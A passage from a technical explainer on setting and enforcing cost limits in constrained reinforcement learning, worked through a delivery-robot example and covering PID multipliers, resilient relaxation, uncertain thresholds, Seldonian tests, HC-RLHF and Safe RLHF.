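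### Two limits that cannot both hold

In the earlier example, the robot can meet either the city's limit of 2 incidents per 100 trips or the customers' limit of 20% late deliveries, but not both. When two limits conflict like this, both multipliers grow, and the units of measurement determine which limit the robot breaks.

As the multipliers grow, the reward stops mattering. In the long run, the averages settle where the sum of the squared excesses is smallest. If the program records lateness in percentage points, the robot averages 2.99 incidents with 20.1% of deliveries late. If it records lateness as a fraction between 0 and 1, the robot averages 2.01 incidents with 29.9% late. An engineer who picks the unit out of habit therefore decides whether the city or the customers get roughly what they asked for. (This assumes the same step size for both multipliers, and changing one of the step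 sizes would also shift the result.)

### Average guarantees and final policies

After the revision to d = 5, the loop uses A on one step in six and B on the others, so its average exactly meets the limit. But the operator will probably deploy whichever policy is in memory when training stops. If that is A, the robot will cause 10 incidents per 100 trips, twice the limit, even though the training record shows an average of 5.

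*Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) describes the same gap in constrained learning more generally. Methods that update multipliers approach the best objective value, but they guarantee that the constraints are met only if the user randomises over all the models produced during training instead of using the final one. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Hounie, Porras-Valenzuela and Ribeiro, 2024) reports that Elenter and colleagues also bound how far a single model can fall short, and that many experiments have ended with good models.

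The operator could save the policies from training and draw one at random before each trip, leaving out the early ones. An average over the first 1,000 steps after the revision gives 4.5 incidents and a reward of 7.7, because it includes the 121 steps on C. An average over the last 600 gives 5 incidents and a reward of 8.33. However, hundreds of large networks take a lot of storage, and some stakeholders won't accept a random choice of policy. The operator could instead test the saved policies and deploy the best one that meets the limit by itself, which is B, with a reward of 8. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' remedy, which keeps updating λ after deployment, avoids storing old policies but still sends the robot out on A some of the time.

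### Controlling the multiplier

The ordinary update sets λ from a running total of excesses. A PID controller, a standard device in engineering, adds two terms. With e = J_C − d, it sets

λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I × (sum of past e) + K_D × (latest change in J_C)),

where the three K's are constants that the engineer chooses. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative, and the ordinary update is the integral term alone.

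The extra terms help because a network changes its behaviour gradually. Under the ordinary update, λ keeps rising until the cost has fallen to the limit. By then λ is too high, so the cost falls well below the limit before λ comes back down. The proportional term already shrinks while the cost is falling towards the limit. With K_P = 0.05 and d = 5, it adds 0.25 to λ when the cost is 10 and 0.05 when the cost is 6, and it subtracts a little once the cost is below 5. The derivative term raises λ when the cost is climbing, even if the cost is still below the limit.

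Tomilin and colleagues compared PPO-Lagrangian with a PID version on their Doom tasks. The table shows three of the six tasks at each level of difficulty: the health-item and target-shooting tasks described earlier, and one in which the agent carries weapons back to base without overloading itself.

| Task and level | Limit | PPO-Lagrangian reward | PPO-Lagrangian cost | PID reward | PID cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
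| Weapons, 1 | 50 | 7.51 | 52.41 | 8.99 | 49.79 |
| Weapons, 2 | 50 | 4.50 | 53.50 | 5.50 | 50.30 |
| Weapons, 3 | 50 | 2.03 | 31.89 | 2.78 | 33.89 |
| Health items, 1 | 5 | 36.37 | 5.25 | 38.19 | 4.90 |
| Health items, 2 | 5 | 28.75 | 5.72 | 32.92 | 5.15 |
| Health items, 3 | 5 | 8.02 | 9.74 | 13.51 | 5.14 |
| Targets, 1 | 5 | 29.09 | 5.61 | 43.27 | 5.03 |
| Targets, 2 | 5 | 18.87 | 5.61 | 27.23 | 5.12 |
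| Targets, 3 | 5 | 12.22 | 5.29 | 14.51 | 4.97 |

The PID version earned more reward in all nine comparisons and had a lower cost in eight. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit in eight of the nine, by 95% on the hardest health-item level. Tomilin and colleagues attribute these violations to the constant adjustment of its multiplier. They describe the PID version as consistently meeting the constraints, which is a slight overstatement because it exceeded five of these nine limits, though by no more than 3%.

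These are good results for a small change to the update rule, but they don't show how safe a single trained policy is. Each figure averages the last ten measurements from five training runs, so a policy well under the limit can offset one well over it. The PID version also wasn't always best. On the hardest health-item level, a method called P3O beat it on both reward (14.29) and cost (4.19).

A PID controller doesn't fix wind-up by itself. If the running total contributes 50 to λ and the robot is on C with d = 5, the proportional term in the example above subtracts only 0.2. The engineer also needs to limit the running total.

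Bohez and colleagues' remedy for instability is to normalise the weights. In the notation of rewards and costs, they divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, which gives

J_R/(1 + λ) − λ(J_C − d)/(1 + λ).

The two weights now add up to 1, so the objective stays within a fixed range however large λ becomes. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so the robot would still spend 121 steps on C after the revision. Bohez and colleagues also cap λ so that the smaller weight never falls below a chosen minimum. If the reward's weight must be at least 0.1, λ can't exceed 9, and the robot leaves C after 19 steps.

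But if the cap on the multiplier λ is too low, the robot can break a limit that it could have met. At d = 2, the robot won't use C until λ reaches 1.67. With a cap of 1, λ rises to 1 and stays there, so the robot keeps using B and has 4 incidents, twice the limit, however long it trains.

### Loosening a limit at a price

Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make the loosening deliberate. They treat the stated threshold as a starting point and let training choose a relaxation ξ, the amount by which to raise it. The user supplies a relaxation cost h(ξ), which says how undesirable each amount of loosening is. With the signs converted to the notation for costs, the problem is:

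maximise J_R(π) − h(ξ) over policies π and relaxations ξ, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d + ξ.

For a given ξ, the best reward is V(d + ξ), so the task is to maximise V(d + ξ) − h(ξ). Loosening the constraint by one more small unit raises the best reward by the shadow price and raises h by the marginal cost h′(ξ). These are equal at the best ξ, which Ding and colleagues call a resilient equilibrium. It exists under mild conditions, and it is unique if h is strictly convex, which means that each further unit of loosening adds more to h than the one before.

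Let d = 2 and h(ξ) = ξ²/2 for the delivery robot, so h′(ξ) = ξ. The curve V has a slope of 5/3 between 1 and 4 incidents, and setting h′(ξ) equal to this slope gives ξ = 1.67. The threshold rises to 3.67, and the reward rises from 4.67 to 7.44. Subtracting the relaxation cost of 1.39 leaves 6.06, which is more than the 4.67 the robot earns under the original limit.

Training finds ξ by adding one line to the primal-dual loop. After improving the policy, it updates

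ξ ← max(0, ξ + η(λ − h′(ξ))) and λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d − ξ)).

(Ding and colleagues also let ξ move in the opposite direction, to tighten a limit that is too loose.) The loop reaches equilibrium when h′(ξ) = λ. If h(ξ) = βξ²/2, then ξ = λ/β, the rule that *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives for a similar problem in supervised learning. These are the results for the robot at d = 2.

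| β | Relaxation ξ | Threshold in use | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 5.33 | 8.44 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 3.67 | 7.44 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 5.22 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 2.03 | 4.72 |

As β grows, the threshold in use approaches the stated one. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) makes the same point about limits on individual training examples, where an infinite β recovers the original problem.

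The method also prevents wind-up. When the limit is set to an impossible 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold in use becomes 2.17, and λ settles around 1.67 instead of growing indefinitely.

### Guarantees and experiments

Ding and colleagues prove results for two algorithms. The first adds the relaxation update to a standard primal-dual method. After T steps, its average shortfall in the objective and its average constraint violation are both at most a constant divided by √T, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps. Because this guarantee is about averages, it has the weakness described above.

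The second algorithm, which is "optimistic", makes a provisional update at each step, then uses the gradients measured there for the real one, which damps the oscillation. Its final policy and relaxation come within ε of the best after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². This guarantee requires a strongly convex h, a positive chance of starting in every state, and a single best pattern of visits to the states. Both algorithms' guarantees apply to problems with finitely many states and actions. Ding and colleagues leave learning from samples and approximating policies with neural networks to later work.

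The Slater condition has to hold only for the relaxed threshold, and the guarantees also apply to that threshold rather than the original. At d = 2, the robot has 3.67 incidents even if the algorithm converges perfectly, and this does not count as a violation in the proofs.

In all three experiments, the researchers began with limits that no policy could meet. The first experiment used a random problem with 20 states and 5 actions. If we define the cost as 10 minus the quantity they wanted to be high, the limit was 2, but no policy could get the cost below 4.44. With relaxation costs of 0.2ξ² and ξ², both algorithms converged to the correct answer, which the researchers had calculated separately. With 0.03ξ², the optimistic algorithm converged but the other kept oscillating.

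The second experiment used the base and two outposts from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' example. The agent had to spend at least 70% of its (discounted) time at one outpost and 75% at the other, which is impossible because the two add up to 145%. It also had to spend as much of its remaining time as possible at the base. Both algorithms loosened both requirements, one more than the other, and the agent neither stayed away from the base entirely nor always returned to it immediately.

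In the third, a robot in a 10-by-10 grid faced the same demands, and *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* compares the optimistic algorithm with and without relaxation. Without relaxation, the robot never monitored the base area, the only source of reward, whereas with it the robot divided its time among all three areas. This clearly shows what an impossible limit can do to a policy, but the problems are tiny and the researchers chose the relaxation costs themselves.

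The idea comes from supervised learning. In *Resilient Constrained Learning*, Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023) introduced the balance between the gain from loosening a requirement and a user-defined cost. They took the word "resilient" from ecology, where it describes systems that adapt to disruption by changing how they operate. They tested the method on image classifiers that should ignore certain changes to a picture, and on models trained across several sources with different data.

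The 2024 forecasting study by Hounie and colleagues applied relaxation more widely, in 288 combinations of model, dataset and forecast length. The researchers limited the average error at each future time step, and treated these limits as soft because they didn't know which levels were attainable. Even so, they tried six starting limits in each setting and reported the best. Relaxation made a poor starting limit less damaging, but they still needed to choose a good one.

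### Who sets the price of loosening

Choosing the relaxation cost is itself a value judgement. At the resilient equilibrium for d = 2 and h(ξ) = ξ²/2, the last bit of loosening gains 167 points of reward per additional incident. Someone has to decide whether that rate is acceptable, and an engineer who picks β because it makes training run smoothly has not done so. Stakeholders may find a curve of rising penalties harder to judge than a limit.

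A quadratic cost also means that training always loosens a binding limit with a positive shadow price, because h′(0) = 0 and the first small amount of loosening adds almost nothing to the cost. Residents who ask for a limit of 2 get 3.67. If they work out the rule, they will ask for 0.33 next time to get 2.

The threshold in use also changes with business conditions, much as the incident rate does under a fixed weight. If every delivery doubles in value, the robot's threshold rises from 3.67 to 4.

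A linear cost, h(ξ) = κξ, avoids some of these problems. Its marginal cost is κ from the start, so training loosens the limit only if the shadow price is above κ. With κ = 2, the robot keeps to a limit of 2, because the shadow price there is only 1.67. Training raises an impossible limit of 0.5 to 1, the lowest that any policy can meet. A linear cost is probably the better choice when stakeholders want a limit to be loosened only when necessary.

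Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) prove in *Everywhere Learning* that a linear penalty for relaxing a limit is equivalent to capping the limit's multiplier. Their proof covers supervised learning with a limit on every data point, but the same reasoning applies to the robot. A cap of κ on λ therefore sets a penalty for exceeding the limit, whether or not the engineer thinks of it that way. The robot that stayed on B at d = 2 had a cap of 1, which in effect set the penalty at 100 points per extra incident.

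### Fixed limits and priority orders

Some limits should not be loosened to gain reward. If the city has told residents that the robot will cause at most 2 incidents per 100 trips, they can object to losing some of that protection just because careful driving turned out to reduce reward too much. If no policy can meet the limit, the operator can keep the robot off the streets or ask the city for a new limit. The operator can still run resilient training in simulation and propose the result to the city, which may refuse it.

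Relaxing a limit is easier to defend when the limit was a guess and loosening it harms nobody who relied on it. Ding and colleagues give the example of dividing a budget among several users, where each user's share still has to be determined.

An engineer who wants a fixed limit without a growing multiplier can use the method of Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*. They multiply each reward by a weight that depends on x, the cost so far in the run plus the expected cost still to come:

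weight = b^d (1 − b^(x − d)) / (b^d − 1), with b > 1.

The weight is 1 when x = 0 and 0 when x = d, and it falls steeply beyond that. With b = 3 and d = 25, it is 0.89 at a cost of 23, 0.67 at 24, −2 at 26 and −8 at 27. The weight doesn't depend on a running total, so revising the limit changes it immediately, but the policy still has to learn from the new weights.

The method helps less when the limit is impossible to meet. Zhang and Guo clip the estimate of future cost at d to keep training stable, so at the start of a run, actions that will exceed the limit get a weight of 0 whether they exceed it slightly or by a lot.

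When several limits conflict, stakeholders can rank them instead of setting a penalty for violating each one. Training first gets as close as possible to meeting the top-ranked limit, then does the same for the next without doing worse on the first, and optimizes reward last. These are the results for the city's limit of 2 incidents and the customers' limit of 20% late deliveries.

| Top priority | Incidents per 100 trips | Late deliveries | Reward |
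|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 2 | 30% | 4.67 |
| Lateness | 3 | 20% | 6.33 |

The choice between fractions and percentage points produced almost the same two outcomes. With a ranking, the stakeholders choose between the outcomes openly and don't have to say how many late parcels are as bad as one injury.

However, a strict ranking allows no trade-offs. If the city lowered its limit to 1, the robot would have to use C on every trip and deliver 40% of parcels late, even if the residents would have accepted 1.1. A ranking suits limits that differ greatly in importance, such as those on injuries and delays, but it suits two similar harms poorly because a tiny reduction in the higher-ranked harm could justify a large increase in the other.

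### Looser limits early in training

A limit that a trained robot can meet may be impossible for an untrained one. Suppose d = 5 and, for the first 100 steps, the robot causes at least 6 incidents per 100 trips whatever it tries. The multiplier rises by at least 0.1 a step and reaches 10. Even if the robot then learns all three policies at once, it will spend 21 steps on C before it tries anything faster. A real learner may stay on C much longer, as Roy and colleagues found when their agents settled into a trivial behaviour that broke no limits.

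The engineer can avoid this by starting with a loose limit and tightening it on a schedule, such as

d_k = d + (d_start − d) × max(0, 1 − k/K),

where k is the current step and K is the step at which the final limit takes effect. K has to be long enough for the robot to learn its task, and training must continue well past it, because only the later steps test the policy against the agreed limit. If the multiplier keeps rising after step K while the cost stays flat, the final limit may be out of reach.

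Bohez and colleagues, who minimise energy use subject to a constraint on task success, get a similar effect by instead starting the multiplier at its maximum. The robot therefore concentrates on learning the task first and saves energy later.

There is little direct evidence about schedules for the limit itself. The curriculum that nearly tripled the reward on the hardest health-item level made the task harder in stages. Tomilin and colleagues say that research combining such curricula with constrained training is sparse.

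In simulation, the early incidents under a schedule hurt nobody. But if the robot learns on real streets, a starting limit of 10 allows 10 real incidents per 100 trips, and residents agreed to only 5. The operator should either run the loose phase in simulation or ask the stakeholders to approve the whole schedule, including the starting limit and the date when the final limit takes effect.

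## Allowing for uncertainty in the threshold and in the measured cost

Suppose the delivery robot's limit is 5 incidents per 100 trips and the operator has recorded 4.5. The robot may still be over the limit. The 5 may be an estimate based on an official's inconsistent answers, or the official may have changed her mind since giving them. The 4.5 may be wrong because the operator counted too few trips or because the robot's sensors miss some incidents. Or the 4.5 may be accurate only for a simulator or for quieter streets than the ones where the robot will work next. Collecting more data of the same kind helps with inconsistent answers and short records, but not with an outdated limit, sensors that miss incidents, or data from the wrong setting.

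### A rule for an uncertain threshold

Suppose the city will announce its limit next month, but the operator has to train the robot now. The operator thinks that limits of 2, 4 and 9 are equally likely. Let D be the limit that the city will announce, and let L be the penalty, in points of reward per trip, for each incident per 100 trips above it. The operator should train with the threshold d that maximises

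V(d) − L × E[max(d − D, 0)].

| Training threshold d | V(d) | Average excess over D | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.67 | 0 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| 4 | 8.00 | 0.67 | 7.33 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 8.33 | 1.33 | 7.00 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 9.67 | 4.00 | 5.67 | −14.33 |

The best limit to train for is 4 when L = 1 and 2 when L = 6. Training for 5, the average of the three limits, is worse than training for 4 in both cases.

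To see why, consider raising d by a small amount. The reward rises at the rate V′(d), the shadow price. The penalty rises only if the city's limit turns out to be below d, so on average it rises at the rate L × Pr(D < d). The operator should therefore keep raising d as long as

Pr(D < d) < V′(d)/L.

Between 2 and 4, the probability on the left is 1/3. The ratio on the right is 1.67 at L = 1, so the operator should go on to 4, but it is only 0.28 at L = 6, so the operator should stop at 2. Between 4 and 9, the probability is 2/3 and the ratio at L = 1 is 0.33, so the operator should stop at 4. The same reasoning gives 4 for any L between 0.5 and 5.

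Where the trade-off curve is straight, the best d is the V′/L quantile of D, meaning the value that D falls below with probability V′/L. Uncertainty about the limit therefore weakens the penalty. If the city had definitely chosen 2, any L above 1.67 would keep the robot at 2. If there is only a one-in-three chance that the limit is 2, L has to be above 5.

The rule also applies to the Bayesian search described earlier, which gives a probability for every possible limit. Suppose the official's limit is roughly normally distributed around 5, with a standard deviation of 1. At L = 1, the operator should train for the 33rd percentile, 4.57, which leaves a safety margin of 0.43. If asking more questions halves the standard deviation, the margin halves too. At L = 6, the best threshold is 4, where the curve kinks.

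Someone still has to choose L. Stakeholders who don't want to quantify how bad a violation is could instead name an acceptable probability of exceeding the true limit. If they accept 10%, the training threshold should be 3.72 in the normal example and 2 in the example with three limits.

### Learning a threshold from noisy readings

*Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) considers a system that has to discover its thresholds while it learns. Their examples include a self-driving car in a country with unfamiliar traffic laws and a trial of a drug whose safe dose is still unknown. At every step, the system observes a noisy reading of the threshold as well as the reward and the cost.

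Zuo and He's constraints require a quantity g, between 0 and 1 at each step, to total at least α over H steps. Setting the per-step cost to c = 1 − g and the threshold to d = H − α turns this into J_C ≤ d. Raising the estimate of α, as their system does to be cautious, therefore lowers the estimate of d.

Their algorithm, SPOT, estimates the threshold by averaging recent readings for the same state, action and step. It uses a growing window, which covers a fixed share w of all the runs so far. The estimate d̂ comes with a confidence radius,

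ζ = min{H, √(4H² ln(mSAHT/δ)/N)}.

Here N is the number of readings in the average (at least 1), m is the number of constraints, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and T is the total number of runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, every true threshold is within its radius ζ of the estimate d̂. The pessimistic version of SPOT trains with d̂ − ζ and the optimistic version with d̂ + ζ. Zuo and He also suggest a setting that blends the two.

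This radius can be very large. Suppose each trip of the delivery robot is a run with a single choice between A, B and C, and let T be one million and δ be 0.05. After 1,000 readings the radius is 0.27, or 27 incidents per 100 trips. Reducing it to 1 incident per 100 trips takes about 716,000 readings. The formula assumes only that each reading is between 0 and 100 incidents per 100 trips. If the operator knows that the limit and all the readings are between 0 and 10, the same argument gives a radius one-tenth as large. About 7,160 readings are then enough, which is feasible for a sensor but not for a permit office.

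The rest of SPOT is a primal-dual loop that uses the cautious or hopeful threshold to adjust the multiplier. It also caps the multiplier at

(best reward − reward of a safer policy) / (the safer policy's room to spare).

For the robot at d = 5, policy C is 4 incidents below the threshold, so the cap is (8.33 − 3)/4 = 1.33. This is well above the correct multiplier of 1/3, so unlike the arbitrary cap in the earlier example, it doesn't cause violations.

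Zuo and He prove bounds on reward regret and violation over T runs. Reward regret is the total shortfall from the best constrained reward, and violation is the sum of J_C − d. Ignoring logarithmic factors, both bounds grow as √T, so quadrupling the number of runs halves the bound on the average per run. Earlier algorithms that are given the threshold in advance have bounds of the same order.

Pessimism increases the bound on reward regret by a factor that depends on √(SA/w). With a single constraint, however, the versions with and without pessimism have almost the same bound on violations, so the main reason to use the pessimistic version is that a lower threshold allows less cost. In the violation total, costs below the threshold offset costs above it, as they do under any limit on an average.

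The pessimistic guarantee assumes that some policy meets the cautious threshold, d̂ − ζ, with room to spare. At the start of training, the radius is as wide as the range of possible thresholds, so d̂ − ζ is zero or less and no policy can do this. An operator would need some readings before training to satisfy the assumption.

### When the limit changes

A window that drops old readings helps SPOT follow a changing threshold. Suppose the true threshold falls from 5 to 2 after 1,000 runs. The table shows the average reading after the change, ignoring noise.

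| Runs so far | All readings (w = 1) | Latest half (w = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,500 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 2,000 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

But the window also grows, so SPOT reacts more slowly the longer it has been running. If the limit changed after 100,000 runs, the half-length window would include data from the old limit until another 100,000 runs had passed. The confidence radius doesn't allow for this delay, because the proof compares the estimate with a fixed average threshold. Zuo and He describe thresholds that change over time, but their guarantee doesn't cover them.

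A city that changes its limit will normally tell the operator, who can discard the old readings at once. Gradual changes in opinion are harder to notice. The operator could ask the same questions every few months and widen the margin as the last set of answers gets older.

### Noise and disagreement

Averaging is appropriate when one person's answers vary around a stable view. If an official names limits of 3, 5, 4 and 6 on four occasions, 4.5 is a sensible estimate, and more answers will improve it. But more answers won't correct a steady bias. If the operator's first question anchored the official's answers 2 points too high, the estimate will become more precise but stay about 2 points too high.

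With several stakeholders, averaging can hide a lasting disagreement. If residents always answer 2, the regulator 4 and the operator 9, and each answers equally often, SPOT's estimate converges to 5, a limit none of them gave. The radius shrinks towards zero, so even the pessimistic version converges to 5 and gives the residents no extra protection. SPOT in effect applies the mean rule, which gives stakeholders an incentive to exaggerate.

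As with pooled labels, it is better to estimate each stakeholder's limit separately and then combine the estimates. Suppose the stakeholders have agreed to use the median, and the estimates are 2 ± 0.5 for the residents, 4 ± 1 for the regulator and 9 ± 2 for the operator. The median of the lower ends is 3 and the median of the upper ends is 5, so the median limit is between 3 and 5 if all three ranges are correct. The operator can choose a margin within that range, where the remaining uncertainty is about what people want.

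### Testing a policy against its limit

Once the threshold is settled, the operator has to show that the robot meets it. Let p̂ be the share of n test trips with an incident. An approximate upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence, is

p̂ + 1.645 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

With a limit of 4 incidents per 100 trips and a test of 1,000 trips, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the robot's incident rate is below the limit only if the observed rate is below about 3.1 per 100. An exact binomial calculation is slightly stricter and allows at most 29 incidents. If the true rate were 4 per 100, the robot would have 29 or fewer incidents only about 4% of the time.

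A robot whose true rate is 2.9 would still fail this test nearly half the time. Training has to target a lower rate for the robot to be fairly sure of passing, as this table shows for the exact test.

| Test trips | Highest observed rate that passes | True rate that passes nine times in ten | Reward at that true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.1 | None (no policy is this safe) |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 5.17 |
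| 10,000 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 7.00 |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 7.67 |

Without a margin, the robot could earn 8 points per trip at a limit of 4. The margin needed for a short test lowers this reward by 2.83 points, most of which a longer test would recover. Very rare harms require long tests even if no harm occurs. It takes about 3 million trips without a serious injury to show, with 95% confidence, that the injury rate is below one in a million trips.

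These figures assume that trips are independent and that the sensors detect every incident. If incidents always come in pairs, 1,000 trips provide less information, and the pass mark falls from 29 incidents to 24. If the sensors miss one incident in five, a true rate of 4 is recorded as 3.2, and the robot should have at most 22 recorded incidents to pass. The operator can estimate the miss rate by having people review a sample of the recordings.

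Repeated testing makes a pass less convincing. If each of ten unsafe versions of the robot has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. An operator who keeps adjusting the policy until it passes may end up with an unsafe policy that passed by luck.

### Algorithms that can decline to return a policy

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in 2019, build the test into the learning algorithm. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a fictional character, if it meets the user's constraints with a stated probability. In the notation of costs, this means

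Pr(J_C(π) ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ,

where π is the policy that the algorithm returns, and the probability refers to the random data it learns from. The algorithm splits its data in two. It uses one part to choose a candidate policy that it expects to pass, and the other part to test that candidate. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

One test of the Seldonian algorithm used a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, for whom a policy calculates the insulin dose before each meal. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. Its threshold was the amount of low blood sugar under the initial policy, so nobody had to choose a number. This is a convenient way to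 set d if people already accept the current level of harm.

Declining to return a policy is safe only if the fallback is safe. A patient can stay on the current treatment, and a delivery robot can stay in the depot. But if a company's new chatbot fails, the company may keep running the old one, which may be worse.

### High-confidence training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) applies the Seldonian approach to RLHF. Its method, HC-RLHF, learns a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harmfulness from separate sets of human comparisons. Like the earlier method Safe RLHF, it then trains the language model to be helpful while keeping its average cost below a threshold, but it adds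 a margin and a final test.

During training, the condition is

average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ d.

The average cost must be K standard deviations below the threshold, where K depends on the size of the training batches, the size of the test set and the permitted failure probability δ. With δ = 0.1, a batch of 128 responses and a test set of 4,000, K is about 0.5. Chittepu and colleagues deliberately make this margin large because they check the constraint many times during training and could otherwise settle on a model that looks safe only on the training data.

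The final test uses prompts that were not used in training. It calculates an upper confidence limit on the average cost, using the t-distribution, and rejects the model if that limit is above the threshold. With 4,000 prompts, the limit is only about 0.02 standard deviations above the average, so a model that meets the training condition should pass easily.

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models (Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B). They used GPT-4o mini to compare these models' answers to 100 new prompts with those of models trained by Safe RLHF.

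| Model and criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

Surprisingly, the answers were also more helpful under the stricter constraint. But HC-RLHF used its own policy-gradient method for training, so the two methods may differ in more than the margin, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of caution.

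In 30 independent runs on the smallest model with δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. This puts the true failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just enough to support the guaranteed limit of 10%. However, every candidate passed the final test, so the experiment shows that the training margin works but doesn't show whether the test catches unsafe models.

In a further test at five thresholds, from 0 down to −12, HC-RLHF met all of them, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12. With only one run at each threshold, the test is weak evidence about failure rates, but it suggests that training without a margin becomes less reliable as the limit tightens.

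A more basic limitation is that the guarantee applies to the learned cost, not to actual harm. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on comparisons, leaving out the extra terms in Safe RLHF that push the costs of harmful and harmless answers to opposite sides of zero. Comparisons don't determine a zero point, so subtracting 10 from every learned cost could turn a failing language model into a passing one without contradicting any comparison. A threshold of 0 therefore doesn't correspond to any level of harm that a person has judged acceptable. The 30 trials couldn't reveal this problem because they used the same cost model to check whether each result was safe.

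The proof also assumes that the average cost in the test follows a normal distribution. This is usually a good approximation with thousands of prompts, but Thomas and colleagues would call the method "quasi-Seldonian" because it relies on one. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the assumption if the costs are bounded, but it is much stricter. In the 1,000-trip test of the delivery robot, it would allow one incident instead of 29. Finally, the prompts in use have to resemble those in the test, but Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

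Instead of relying on the cost model, a developer could have people label a random sample of the final model's answers as acceptable or not. The exact test used for the delivery robot would then apply directly to the share of unacceptable answers, though the labellers could still make mistakes.

### Environments that differ from training

However many trips it includes, a test on quiet streets doesn't show what will happen on busy ones. Sun, He and colleagues (2024) warn in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* that a policy that satisfies a constraint in training can easily violate it in a real environment. A robust CMDP addresses this by replacing the single model of the environment with a set of possible models. In the version that Wang, Miao and Zou (2022) propose in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the policy must meet its limits under every model in the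 set, and it maximises its worst-case reward across the set.

Suppose the delivery robot may cause up to 50% more incidents on its new streets, so that A, B and C could cause as many as 15, 6 and 1.5 per 100 trips. The mix of A and B that just meets a limit of 5 on the old streets could then cause 7.5. To guarantee at most 5, the robot has to use B on 78% of trips and C on the rest, which earns 6.89 points per trip instead of 8.33. If the new streets turn out to be like the old ones, the robot will cause only 3.33 incidents per 100 trips, and the operator will have given up 1.44 points per trip to guard against an increase that didn't happen.

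In this example, robust training is the same as dividing the limit by 1.5. In general, though, the worst environment depends on the policy. Heavy crowds might matter most for a fast robot and long detours for a slow one, so no single margin would suit both. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* mentions an early heuristic method that ignored this dependence and therefore had no guarantee of converging. The paper's algorithm uses no multipliers, so the failure of strong duality described earlier does not affect it. In a grid world, this algorithm stayed safe when the environment changed, whereas a similar non-robust method could break the worst-case limit.

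The set of models can easily be too broad. Wang and colleagues study a δ-contamination set, in which a share δ of the transition probabilities can be anything. As a rough equivalent, suppose a share δ of the robot's trips could end in an incident whatever the robot does. With δ = 2%, policy B's worst-case rate rises from 4 to 5.92. Once δ exceeds about 4%, even policy C's worst-case rate is above the limit of 5.

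*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) distinguishes an objective that is robust only in the constraint from one that is robust in both the constraint and the reward. Applying the worst case only to the constraint seems better for stakeholders who want firm protection from injuries but can tolerate a bad month for deliveries.

Margins for different kinds of uncertainty can also accumulate unnoticed. Suppose an official would accept 5 incidents per 100 trips but says 4 to be safe. An engineer divides this by 1.5 to allow for busier streets, which gives 2.67, and then aims for 2.2 so that the robot will probably pass a test of 10,000 trips. At 2.2 incidents per 100 trips, the robot earns 5 points per trip, compared with 8.33 at 5 incidents per 100. The operator should therefore ask the official for the limit she would actually accept,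 and show her each margin and how much it reduces the reward.

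## Setting thresholds in language-model training

For a chatbot, the state is the user's prompt, the action is the answer, the reward measures helpfulness and the cost measures harm. Developers usually train a second model to score answers for harm, because no sensor can count harmful answers the way a robot's sensors count collisions. The threshold limits the average of those scores.

### Who decides what in Safe RLHF

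In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) combined constrained reinforcement learning with human feedback, as far as they knew for the first time. Over three rounds, they trained Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that initially gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts.

In each round, paid annotators marked every answer as safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm. The annotators also ranked answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. These rankings can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is more helpful but a refusal is safer. An annotator who gives one overall ranking has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety,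 compared with 62% on a single overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings train the reward model. The cost model C learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. For each pair of answers, its training loss is

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂)),

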